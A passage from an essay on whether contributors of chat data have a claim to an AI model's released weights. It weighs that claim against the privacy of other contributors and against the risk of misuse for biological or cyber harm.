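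*Deep Ignorance* suggests filtering the training data as a partial solution. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in only a few documents, and facts about a private person usually fit that description. The surest way to keep such a fact out of a published model is to leave the conversation out of training. But someone whose chats the company left out did not help make the model, which weakens their claim to the weights. That claim is easiest to reconcile with privacy when the contribution, such as a corrected dual ending, contains nothing personal.

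### When contributors want opposite things

Hanka wants the weights so that her group can keep a model that uses the dual correctly. Her neighbour, who corrected the medicine dose, described his illness in the same conversation. He wants the company to keep the weights on its servers, where it can still block answers that reveal his illness. Both helped improve the model, so contribution alone is no reason to favour one person's wishes over the other's.

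Adding up gains and losses doesn't settle whether to release a model either. Suppose 900 of 1,000 contributors would each gain €20 from release, while the other 100 would each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of having their conversations exposed, at a cost of €50,000. The total gain of €18,000 exceeds the expected loss of €5,000, but the 100 never agreed to bear that risk for the others' benefit, and money wouldn't make their conversations private again. A vote has the same problem, because the 900 would outvote the 100.

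Hanka would also have more options than her neighbour if the decision went against her. If the company withholds the weights, she can use the hosted model, ask for a guaranteed period of access or switch to another open model. If it publishes them, her neighbour has no comparable alternative. The company can also release a model next year that it withheld this year, but it can't take back weights it has published. That is a good reason to wait when the size of the privacy risk is unknown, at least if the company keeps the model available meanwhile.

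The company could avoid most of the conflict by asking users before it trains. Those who accept publication could contribute to a model that the company intends to release, and the others to a hosted one. Running two versions would cost more. The first group's chats would still need careful filtering, because their consent wouldn't cover the pupils and relatives they mention. If the company has already trained a model on everybody's chats, it would have to test the model thoroughly for leaks or retrain it without the private chats.

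### Contribution and danger to other people

Suppose testing showed that the weights contained nothing private. Hanka's claim could still conflict with the safety of people who never contributed, if someone might use the model to attack a hospital or make a pathogen. A claim based on contribution is a claim against the company, which can repay her from what it owns but isn't entitled to put strangers in danger to do so. Similarly, a technician who helped build a virus laboratory may deserve more pay, but the laboratory wouldn't owe the technician a virus sample.

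Money, an account on the hosted model or a fund for Sorbian schools would also compensate her without putting anyone at risk. So even a strong claim to benefit gives very little reason to accept a serious risk. The general advantages of openness might be a reason to accept it, but they don't depend on her contribution.

Some risks are too small to defeat her claim. Someone could use an open model to write a more convincing fraudulent letter, but societies accept dangers of that size from printers and telephones. If a model adds almost nothing to what people can already do, a company's promise to its contributors, or even a weak claim of fairness, could be enough to justify releasing it.

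The answer changes when an altered copy could give many people substantial new help in causing mass harm. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is a reasonable marker because it depends on what a novice could do, regardless of how capable other companies' models are. But it is hard to apply, because open models now outscore experts on written questions and those scores don't show how close the models are to the threshold. OpenAI treated a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025, and the best open models are now only a few months behind closed ones.

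A model below that level can still be dangerous to release if it is well ahead of the best open models, particularly in cybersecurity, because release would give defenders less time to prepare. Contributors' case for getting a model's weights is therefore weakest when the model is a company's newest, which is often the one they most want, and becomes stronger as open models catch up.

Open models have overtaken GPT-4o, for example, so publishing it now would probably give attackers little they couldn't get from Kimi K3. OpenAI would mainly need to check first whether the model can repeat what people, including some of those campaigning for its release, told it in private.
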